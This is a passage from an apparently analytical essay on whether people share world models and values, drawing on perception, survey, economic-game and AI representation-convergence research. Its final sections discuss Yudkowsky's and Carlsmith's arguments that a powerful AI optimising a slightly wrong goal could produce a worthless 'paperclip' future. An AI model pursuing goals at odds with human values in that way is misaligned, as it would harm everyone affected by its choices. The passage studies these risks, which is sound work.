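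When the researchers combined the ratings into positive and negative scores, people disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. The average distance between two people's scores was 0.88 for those faces, 0.72 for the happy ones and 0.71 for the sad ones. But people's ratings of how happy a face looked differed more for the plainly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So people disagreed even about clear cases, although in this experiment they disagreed mostly about degree.

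Differences like these often don't change what people expect. Someone who thinks seals are graceful and someone who doesn't will both predict that a seal will dive when a polar bear comes near.

### Politics, religion and the sky

In politics, people disagree about what happened as well as what to call it. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that more than half of the strong Democrats in a 1988 American survey said inflation had got worse during Ronald Reagan's eight years as president, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Similarly, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit had risen under Bill Clinton, when it had fallen.

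Some of this disagreement is cheering for one's own side. In experiments that John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found gaps that payment did not remove, so at least some of the disagreement seems to be sincere.

A table of inflation rates would settle a disagreement about what happened to inflation under Reagan, but other disagreements concern how the world works. In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish *divergence*, in which two people give the same claim different probabilities, from *misalignment*, in which the representations behind their judgements differ. Early sun-centred and earth-centred astronomy described very different universes but predicted much the same positions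 for the planets in the sky. If someone had asked Galileo and Pope Urban VIII for the date of the next eclipse, their answers would have suggested that they agreed about the heavens.

More observations do not necessarily help in such a case. The stars look the same size all year round, as believers in both an earth-centred and a sun-centred universe expected. The first group thought the earth was always equally far from the stars, and the second thought the stars were too distant for the earth's movement to make a visible difference. Observations of Venus, however, could tell the two theories apart.

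A religious believer and an atheist may make the same predictions about harvests and illnesses, but only the believer expects a judgement after death, which nobody alive can check. If the two want different things, this may be because they expect different results from the same act.

Oktar and colleagues apply the distinction to vaccine laws. Two people may agree that scientific research produces vaccines but disagree about making them compulsory because only one trusts academic research. Two others may disagree about who develops vaccines but support the same law because each trusts the institutions they think are responsible. These hypothetical examples show why a few factual questions can't establish that two people share a world model.

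Another of their examples shows that evidence can also widen disagreements about facts. Suppose one person thinks a certain source usually tells the truth, and another thinks it usually misleads. When the source argues that human activity is changing the climate, the first person becomes more confident that it is, and the second becomes less confident. Each further report pushes them further apart. The two people who disagreed about a coin came to agree after ten thousand tosses because they had the same view of how tosses relate to bias. The people in this example disagree about how the reports relate to the truth, so to agree they need evidence about the source.

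### Nearest neighbours in pictures and captions

AI models don't all share the same senses, as most people do. Some learn from pictures and others from text. Huh and colleagues compared the two kinds using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image and its caption, they measured the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items the model represents most similarly. If a vision model's ten neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse and a language model's ten for its caption have two items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The highest average score was 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched on average. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

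Convergence is clearer among models that learn from the same medium. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different designs, training data and objectives. The models that could handle the most visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed both from them and from one another. Models trained on different media have also learned similar relations among colours. The similarities among colours that a model learns from text are roughly those that another model learns from which colours occur together in images, and both are much like the similarities that people perceive.

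Even 0.16 may overstate the agreement between vision and language models. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a set of only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions of items to choose from, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model can match the photograph's caption with one that mentions the same make of car. When they enlarged the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

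Pairs of models from the same medium held steady under the same test. The overlap between vision and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also found that the match with vision models stops improving for more recent language models.

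### How size inflates similarity

Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each other, while other measures compare the whole arrangement at once. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Brbić's group found that larger networks score higher on these broader measures even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. With many neurons and few test items, two sets of pure noise will look related. Suppose two unrelated representations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, all independent and with variance 1, and researchers compare them on n items. The sum of the squared covariances between their dimensions ought to be zero, but on average it comes out at

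d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Some of the models in the comparison had eight times as many dimensions as the test had items.

The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every layer of one network against every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 chances of a lucky match, and two with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920.

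To correct for both, the group shuffled the items so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and recorded the best match between layers. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If the raw score is 0.40 and this threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

The group applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between scores on one common global measure and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance adds little to that measure, only k / (n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, however wide the networks are.

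### Which things are related, and how closely

The group concluded that models converge locally but not globally. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are nearby, while the global measures depend on the distances between all the items.

They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that the two models' networks share. After the correction for size, this overlap also rose with the models' capability, and across the 204 pairs it closely followed neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

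Next, You and colleagues gave full credit for a shared pair of items only if both models also put the two items the same distance apart. The credit is exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' scaled distances, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Credit if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
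| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test will always lower the scores, so it is more informative that their rise with capability also flattened out, both locally and globally. So more capable models agree better on which things are related, but there is much less sign that they are coming to agree on how closely related those things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reviewed these disputes in October in *From Plato to Aristotle* and attributed them largely to different standards of agreement. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the same pair can pass a test of neighbours and fail a test of distances. They are sceptical of the evidence from spanning trees because such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88%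 of those the models shared. The supposedly global result therefore mostly repeats the local one.

But Shi and colleagues also doubt that global convergence has disappeared, and they regard the question as open. The correction for size can remove the trend when researchers report the best match over all layers. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the corrected global measure still rose with the size of the language model.

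### Models that predict the results of actions

Besides sorting pictures and captions, a world model must predict what an action will do. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a rope. Each predictor learned to predict the next scene from recent scenes and actions. All had the same design, but each received its input from a different ready-made vision network.

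Li and colleagues took the predictor that planned best overall as a reference and measured the others' neighbour overlap with it during training. Predictors whose vision networks used the transformer design, which also underlies current language models, generally became more like the reference. The one that used ResNet, an older design, did not. They attribute this difference to the design. However, the ResNet predictor was also much worse at some tasks. It succeeded at pushing the block 26% of the time, against 90% for the reference, so its representations may have differed because it had learned less.

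They also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters to connect them. The best hybrid succeeded in 90% of maze trials and 62% of trials in a harder task with a wall. Its two source predictors had each succeeded in every maze trial, and in 90% and 86% of the wall trials. When the first three layers came from a weaker planner, the hybrids almost always failed at the wall. The successful hybrids show that separately trained predictors can hold information in forms that are easy to translate between. It probably helped that both had learned the same simulated world with the same training objective.

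These predictors were trained without any information about the goal. For planning, the researchers supply a picture of the desired end state, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. The researchers can use the same predictor for a different goal by supplying a different picture.

### Language models and brains

There is some evidence that language models also organise information as human brains do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scanning studies. In 22 of them, the researchers gave people and a model the same material, such as a story, and fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. López-Cardona and colleagues take the evidence as support for the idea that brains and models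 converge.

One of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. Once it allowed for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. This looks like the same inflation that Brbić's group found in comparisons between networks. In another study, a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a growing child, came close to the best possible match, and training on billions of words added little.

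### Who shares more, and what premise 1 can claim

The studies of people and of AI models use different scales, so one can't compare the 14–70% of Marti and colleagues with the 0.16 of Huh and colleagues. Still, two language models that learn from much the same text probably have more similar concepts than two people do. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in the first draft of *Dimensions of Disagreement*, note that networks trained on the same data form similar patterns of similarity despite random differences in training. They suggest that differences between people's concepts may come more from their experiences than from their brains. The ResNet result suggests that design may matter too.

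A vision model and a language model probably share less of a model of the world than two people do, because people have the same senses and live among the same kinds of objects. Even people whose senses have differed can quickly come to share more of it. Huh and colleagues cite a study of children who were born blind and later gained sight. The children soon learned to match the shapes they saw to the shapes they knew by touch.

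Two networks with similar representations also don't necessarily share a world model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) draws on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised. If an internal state occurs in response to dogs, but also to horses in bad light, we can't tell from this alone whether it represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or badly lit horse". One influential answer is that what the state represents depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. Scores that compare patterns of similarity don't measure this use, so by themselves they show that two networks organise their inputs alike, not that they hold the same beliefs.

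Premise 1 is false as a claim about everything people believe. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that people perceive the world in much the same way, expect much the same things of physical objects, and often make the same practical predictions even when their concepts or explanations differ. This is enough for the argument when both sides of a dispute accept the relevant predictions, as with the dam. People are much less likely to share predictions in politics and religion, and a quarrel over taxes or vaccines is evidence of different values only if both sides expect roughly the same results from the policy.

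## How far people's values differ when they agree on the facts

Premise 2 is that people's values differ widely and that the differences do not all come from disagreement about the facts. Surveys can show that one person values obedience and another independence, but they can less easily show whether the two would still differ if they expected the same results from raising children to be obedient. Testing either claim requires a way to measure values.

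### How researchers measure values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz treats values as broad goals that people use as guiding principles. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten that people in all cultures recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation (novelty and excitement), self-direction (thinking and acting independently), universalism (concern for everyone, including strangers), benevolence (concern for people one is close to), tradition, conformity and security. Respondents rate more than 50 items, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"), and researchers average the ratings of the items that belong to each value. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) splits the ten into 19.

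The World Values Survey has interviewed people in dozens of countries since 1981. It asks, for example, whether divorce is ever justifiable and which qualities children should learn at home. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Researchers have since asked AI models the same questions.

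Economists tend to trust choices more than ratings, because people can call generosity important without giving anything up. But choices with real money are expensive to study on a large scale, so for *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) first had people in Germany make such choices and also answer many survey questions. They then put the questions that best predicted the choices to 80,000 people in 76 countries.

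Findings about "values" depend partly on the questionnaire, because measures with the same name can give different results. Across 35 countries, Falk and colleagues' measure of altruism had a correlation of only 0.20 with the closest question in the World Values Survey, which could easily be chance. Their measure covers giving money away, while the survey question is about how important it is to do something for the good of society. For trust, the correlation was 0.49.

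### A ranking that most societies share

Societies rank values in much the same order on Schwartz's questionnaire. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how adults in 13 countries rated its ten values, using samples that were representative or nearly so. Benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in the middle, and stimulation, tradition and power came last. The order was almost the same among about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 countries and 19,000 students from 54.

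The mean correlation between each country's ratings and the average of the others was 0.92 for the 13 adult samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students. The lowest among the adult samples was 0.80, for Chile. The questionnaire existed in 39 languages, so the agreement is unlikely to come from the wording of particular items.

The main exceptions were the black African samples, where respondents rated conformity highest and self-direction unusually low. The African student samples had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the international average. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that people in large, crowded households need obedience to get along. However, in six samples, including some from Nigeria and Uganda, the answers did not separate several of the ten values, so rating abstract words on a numerical scale may not have suited those respondents.

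Schwartz and Bardi tentatively explain the shared order by suggesting that every society needs people to cooperate with those close to them, to work and solve problems, and to satisfy some of their own desires. Benevolence meets the most important of these needs. Self-direction helps with the other two without setting people against each other, while pursuing power often harms others. If they are right, living in groups makes people's values more alike, whether or not it makes their beliefs more accurate.

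Anthropologists' records support the same conclusion. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. Curry and his colleagues went through more than 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies and noted whether each society treated these behaviours as good or bad.

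Curry and colleagues found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity* quotes Curry's conclusion that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". A supplement by Curry and colleagues lists earlier surveys with similar results, including one in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia largely agreed on how severely to punish various offences.

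People who agree that two things are good may still disagree about what to do when they conflict. Someone who sees a cousin steal has to choose between helping kin and respecting property, and two societies that approve of both may give opposite advice. Curry and colleagues accept that societies may rank the seven differently. Several of the seven also favor different people depending on who holds them. Two villages that both think it good to help one's own group share a rule but may still go to war over a well. Benevolence, the top value in Schwartz and Bardi's ranking, is likewise about the people one is close to. American students rated it highest of the ten values but put universalism seventh, 1.7 standard deviations below the international average.

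The high correlations are also between averages, which can agree closely even when individuals do not. Suppose each person's ratings are the sum of a shared profile with variance 1 and a personal deviation with variance 2. The ratings of two random people will then have an average correlation of 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. In the average of 200 people, the deviations mostly cancel out and their variance falls to 2/200 = 0.01, so the averages of two such groups correlate at 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A correlation of 0.92 between countries is therefore compatible with a great deal of disagreement within each country.

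### Most of the variation is inside countries

Falk and colleagues measured that disagreement for six traits. For patience, people made five choices between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. The later payment rose or fell after each answer to narrow down the point at which the person would switch. For risk-taking, a similar series offered either an even chance of winning a sum or a smaller amount for certain. For altruism, people imagined unexpectedly receiving 1,000 euros, or a comparable local sum, and said how much they would donate. For positive reciprocity, they chose a thank-you present for a stranger who had helped them when they were lost. People also rated their own willingness to wait, take risks, give, return favours and punish unfair treatment. The researchers measured trust with a single question about whether others have only the best intentions.

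The researchers then calculated how much of the variation between individuals comes from differences between country averages. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

| Trait | Share between countries | Share within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Risk-taking | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 91.8% |
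| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 7.0% | 93.0% |

For each trait, the highest and lowest national averages are at least one standard deviation apart, and the ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. But 86.5% of the variance in patience is within countries, so the typical gap in patience between two people from the same country is √0.865, or 93%, of the gap between two people from anywhere in the world.

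Some of this apparent disagreement is noise, since people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Noise largely averages out of a country's mean but not out of one person's score, so it makes the share of variation within countries look too large. Falk and colleagues correct for this by dividing the between-country share by the correlation between people's answers on two occasions. With a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of such questions, the between-country share for patience doubles to 27%. Even with a very pessimistic correlation of 0.33, it rises only to about 41%.

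Even together, a person's country, age, sex and skill at mathematics account for only 17% of the variation in patience and 13% in altruism. Women are more averse to risk than men in nearly every country, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

These results support the first half of premise 2 for patience, risk, reciprocity and altruism. Trust is different because Falk and colleagues describe it as at least partly a belief. Someone who expects strangers to cheat has a different world model from someone who expects honesty, but both may want the same things from strangers.

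### Forty years of the World Values Survey

In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether values in different countries had become more similar, as one might expect when people share more information. They used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that the World Values Survey has asked since 1981. For each question in each wave of the survey, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average, and then calculated the standard deviation of those averages. A rising standard deviation means that countries are moving apart.

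*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) reports that variation between countries rose by 28% across all 40 values. Countries moved apart on 27 of the questions, and the gaps widened most on personal freedom and obedience. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* lists increases of 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Countries generally did not diverge faster on questions closely tied to religion than on others.

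Most of the change came from rich Western countries. Attitudes there became more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed much the same, as the political scientist Brian Klaas points out in *The Great Global Divergence of Values*, published in The Garden of Forking Paths. Some countries did move in opposite directions. Between the first surveys and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

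Neighbouring countries, however, grew more alike. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) describes an earlier finding that countries joining or applying to join the European Union moved towards the values of its core members between 1992 and 2008. Robin Hanson, who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, suspects that elites around the world are also much closer to the Western trend than their national averages are.

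Information spread over these decades, so the result counts against the simple prediction that people's values converge as they come to share the same information. It is weaker evidence that people who agree on the facts have different values.

Access to the same information does not give people the same beliefs. Television and the internet have reached most countries, but people often prefer national and regional programmes, and some governments block foreign news. People who share a great deal of information also still disagree about religious questions, such as whether there is a judgement after death.

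Respondents have to make predictions to answer some of the survey's questions, such as whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. Klaas reports that about half of respondents worldwide agree that they do, compared with 20–25% in many Western democracies and almost 90% in Jordan and Bangladesh. Two people who care equally about children could still answer differently.

The timing also does not fit a simple explanation based on information. For the values that diverged most, the gap widened mainly up to the fifth wave, in the second half of the 2000s, and then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data for three decades, differences grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but not clearly between the 2000s and the 2010s, when mobile internet access was spreading fastest. Because this comparison follows the same countries throughout, the earlier divergence is unlikely to be only a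 result of the survey adding new ones.

Talhelm, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposes that economic growth gives people the means to act on values they already had. Chinese provinces with a history of rice farming, which required villages to cooperate on irrigation, tend to be more collectivist than wheat-growing ones. Talhelm measured collectivism by indicators such as how many people live alone or in three-generation households. The correlation between rice farming and collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, although both regions grew rich. Talhelm also lists other possible causes, including migration to places with like-minded people and politicians who profit from stressing differences. None of these explanations requires people to disagree about the facts, but the survey data cannot show that people agree about them.

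### Different beliefs, different circumstances

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements about economic policy among disinterested citizens in the West, and especially in the United States, come mostly from different predictions about a policy's effects. Friedman's example was the minimum wage. Supporters and opponents both want everyone to earn a living wage, but supporters expect the law to raise poor people's incomes, while opponents expect it to put many of them out of work. Better economics could in principle settle that dispute. Differences in basic values would remain, but Friedman thought these were much less important.

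In 1998 Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba published a survey of specialists in labour and public economics at leading American universities. They asked for the economists' estimates of economic quantities, their positions on policies and their values, such as how much weight to give equality against efficiency. The economists' policy positions were more closely related to their values than to their estimates. This counts against Friedman's claim, since the respondents had read much the same research. However, someone who favours a policy for any reason may describe their values in a way that fits it.

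In an experiment published in 2015, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave some of about 4,000 Americans information on income inequality and taxes. The information greatly changed how serious a problem they thought inequality was, but barely changed which taxes and benefits they supported. The exception was the estate tax, where support doubled when people learned how few estates pay it, so Friedman was right about many of them on that question. Kuziemko and colleagues attributed the small effects elsewhere partly to low trust in government, which is itself largely a belief about what governments will do with the money.

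In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and past experience. On their account, music lovers get more enjoyment from each further hour of music because they have already listened to a lot of it, not because they have a special taste for it. The same enjoyment therefore takes them less time. Stigler and Becker treated the proposal as a working assumption and defended it by the explanations it made possible.

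It can explain some of what Falk and colleagues measured. Suppose two people both value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. Each can have an even chance of 300 euros or a smaller sum for certain. A person with wealth w should be indifferent between the gamble and a certain gain of

√( w(w + 300) ) − w

To someone who owns 100 euros and has logarithmic utility, a 50% chance of winning 300 euros is worth a certain 100. To someone with the same utility function who owns 10,000 euros, it is worth about 149. If both are offered a certain 120 instead, the poorer person takes it and the richer one gambles. Choices between money now and money later also depend on a person's finances. Someone paying 30% interest on a debt does better to take 100 euros now than 120 in a year, however much they care about the future. The global survey adjusted the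 sums to each country's median income, but not to each person's wealth or debts.

One reply to Stigler and Becker is that their assumption is hard to test, because an economist can always attribute a difference to some unobserved experience. Another is that the assumption brings people's values together less than it seems to. The tastes they assume everyone shares are for one's own health, enjoyment and standing in the eyes of others, so two people who have them can still be rivals, as Ana and Ben are over the last school place. Even if years of practice are the only reason the angler in the valley enjoys the river more than the farmer does, the two will still vote against each other after agreeing on every estimate about the dam.

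### Choices with the facts fixed

In a dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous stranger, who can't respond. The game happens once, and the decider knows how much money each choice will leave each of them with. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments in 2011. On average people gave away about 28% of the money, but 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything.

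In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller varied the game so that different values would lead to different choices. They gave 176 people several sets of tokens to divide, and a token could be worth more to one person than to the other. Suppose someone has 60 tokens, each worth one point if kept and two if given away. A selfish person keeps them all. Someone who wants equal payoffs gives 20, so both get 40 points. Someone who wants the largest total gives all 60, so the stranger gets 120 points and the giver none.

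About 43% of the people followed one of these patterns exactly. After Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest pattern, about 47% of all participants were selfish, 30% preferred equality and 22% preferred the largest total. Nearly everybody also chose consistently across the different sets, as someone with a stable utility function would. These conditions are close to ideal for premise 2, because the participants all had the same instructions and payoffs but wanted different results.

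Choices in a dictator game can still depend on beliefs about the situation. John List reported in 2007 that about 71% of people gave something in an ordinary dictator game, but only 35% did when they could also take a dollar from the other person. The payoffs from giving were the same in both versions, so the new option probably changed what people thought the experimenter expected or what they considered decent behaviour.

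Joseph Henrich and colleagues met a similar problem when they ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half. The researchers thought they refused because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver. So some of the differences between societies in these games come from what people think a gift will lead to. That explanation works less well for differences among students at one university, who have much the same customs around gifts.

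Philosophers stipulate the facts of their dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Edmond Awad and colleagues put both to 70,000 people in 42 countries and reported in 2020 that 81% approved of diverting the trolley but only 51% approved of pushing the man, though each act kills one person and saves five. Some of those who objected to pushing may have doubted that a man's body would stop a trolley, whatever the instructions said. But people who accept the stipulation still disagree, as moral philosophers have for decades.

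So the second half of premise 2 holds for at least two kinds of value, how much weight people give others' interests against their own and their limits on harming one person to help several. These experiments involve small sums or imaginary deaths, so they can't show how much disagreement over an issue such as abortion would remain if everyone agreed on the facts.

### Knowing what is wrong and not caring

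Most people in these experiments care about fairness and other people's lives, but to different degrees. Psychopathy may be a more extreme case, in which a person knows other people's values without holding them, as the con artist does. Clinicians usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 traits, such as lack of remorse, shallow emotion and impulsiveness, scoring each from 0 to 2.

For their 2010 study *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser gave moral dilemmas like the two trolley cases to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 offenders who were not psychopathic and 35 healthy people with no criminal record. The three groups showed the same pattern of judgements, and all judged harm that requires physical contact, such as pushing the man, to be less permissible than harm at a distance. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand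 the difference between right and wrong.

With groups of 14 and 35, however, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The dilemmas are also an odd test of knowing right from wrong, since ordinary people disagree about them. The researchers did not measure how much anyone cared, but inferred it from the psychopaths' diagnosis and behaviour.

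Other studies have found differences in judgement. James Blair reported in 1995 that ten psychopaths, unlike ten other inmates, did not distinguish moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They rated both as wrong even if the person in charge allowed them. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed much of that incentive by telling 109 prisoners that exactly half the acts on a list were morally wrong and asking which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, though some components, including the one for emotional deficits, were associated with slightly worse performance.

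Michael Koenigs and colleagues, also in 2012, found that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to approve of harming one person for a greater benefit. For harm at close quarters, this was true only of psychopaths with low anxiety. In 2018, a meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found a correlation of only about 0.16 between psychopathy and unusual moral decisions, and 0.10 between psychopathy and poorer moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. On this evidence, psychopaths' moral judgement is slightly abnormal. This is a weaker claim than Cima and colleagues' title, but it still leaves most of the gap between what psychopaths know and what they do unexplained.

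Attention may explain some of that gap. In a 2013 brain-scanning study, Harma Meffert and colleagues showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men films of hands hurting or caressing each other. The offenders' brains responded less than the other men's in areas involved in sharing another person's feelings. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel with the people in the films, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seem able to model what others feel, but less likely to do so unless prompted.

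Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must be at least somewhat moved to avoid it. They would say that a psychopath who calls theft wrong means only that other people call it wrong. Even if they are right, the psychopath can still predict that the victim will suffer, that witnesses will be angry and that a court will convict the thief.

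## Whether human differences in values are small or large

People who agree on the facts still differ in how much they give to strangers and in whether they would push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Writers who expect AI to have alien goals usually treat such differences as trivial, while those who cite human disagreement as a warning about AI treat them as vast. The two groups disagree partly because they apply different tests.

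Human differences in values look small in everyday choices. Nearly everyone wants food, health and safe streets, and nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the air. The differences can look large if we consider how one person would rate the world another would make with the power to get exactly what they wanted. The classical and the negative utilitarian could probably serve on the same city council without much trouble, but neither would want the other to have that power.

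### Agreement that ends at the extremes

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018), explains how people can agree on ordinary cases but disagree on extreme ones. Children learn what "happy" means from easy examples, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. Two children can learn slightly different concepts from these examples without noticing. The difference shows only on questions such as whether Finns, who rate their lives highly, are happier than Costa Ricans, who report more positive emotion.

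Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. If someone with unlimited power took one of these systems to its limit, the result might be a universe full of drugged, blissful rats, or one in which everybody sings hymns forever. Alexander compares the systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

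An imperfect correlation alone would not produce such a split. If grip strength and arm strength have a correlation of 0.9, people whose grip is four standard deviations above average will have arms about 3.6 above average, still extraordinarily strong. Alexander accepts that moral systems diverge more sharply than this. To a believer, the universe of blissful rats is an abomination, nowhere near second best. For such a split, the relation between the two systems has to break down outside the familiar cases, and whether it does is the main point in dispute.

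### Why a small error might ruin the future

Yudkowsky thinks the analogy breaks down. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Each of his examples leaves out one human value. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the right feelings, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

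Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, not that every change would be. He doesn't expect a powerful mind to acquire the missing value by itself. He considers human boredom a particular product of evolution, and thinks most possible agents would explore only until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best thing they had found.

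The nearest thing Carlsmith finds to a general argument behind these examples is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Suppose a slightly wrong utility function nearly agrees with the right one about all the outcomes that people normally choose between. An agent with enormous power searches a much larger set of outcomes for the one that scores highest on the wrong function. If the two functions are unrelated outside the normal range, a top score on the wrong one is no evidence of a good score on the right one, and one should expect the chosen outcome to be about as worthless as a random arrangement of matter. Writers on AI risk call such outcomes "paperclips", after an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

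Carlsmith notes that this isn't airtight, because it does not establish when or why the two functions stop agreeing.

### Turning the argument on people

The argument does not depend on the agent being a machine, so Carlsmith asks how many humans would also produce futures that are worthless by each other's standards.

Some people hold values that Yudkowsky considers ruinous. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, or with life in a machine that provides only the feeling of friendship and achievement. If they would still feel this way after careful reflection, Yudkowsky should regard them much as he regards a paperclip-maximizing AI.

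Shared bodies, genes and upbringing may not make people's values similar enough to avoid this problem, because according to the argument from extreme optimisation, even very small differences could do the damage. Even two classical utilitarians might settle on slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then see a universe optimised for the other's idea as filled with the wrong kind of pleasure.

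The usual account of how an AI's goals go wrong also fits people rather well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first powerful AI to be a tangle of impulses, whose eventual goals depend on accidents in how it resolves its internal conflicts. Human minds are also tangles of impulses. And if, as Yudkowsky holds, reality corrects beliefs but not utility functions, people who reflect on their values have no more outside guidance than an AI does. What people want for themselves or their families divides them further, as with the two parents competing for a school place.

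If people followed this reasoning to its end, they would trust nobody else with great power. They could not trust even their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith calls this outlook a deeper atheism because it extends Yudkowsky's distrust of nature and of intelligence as such to other people and to one's later self.

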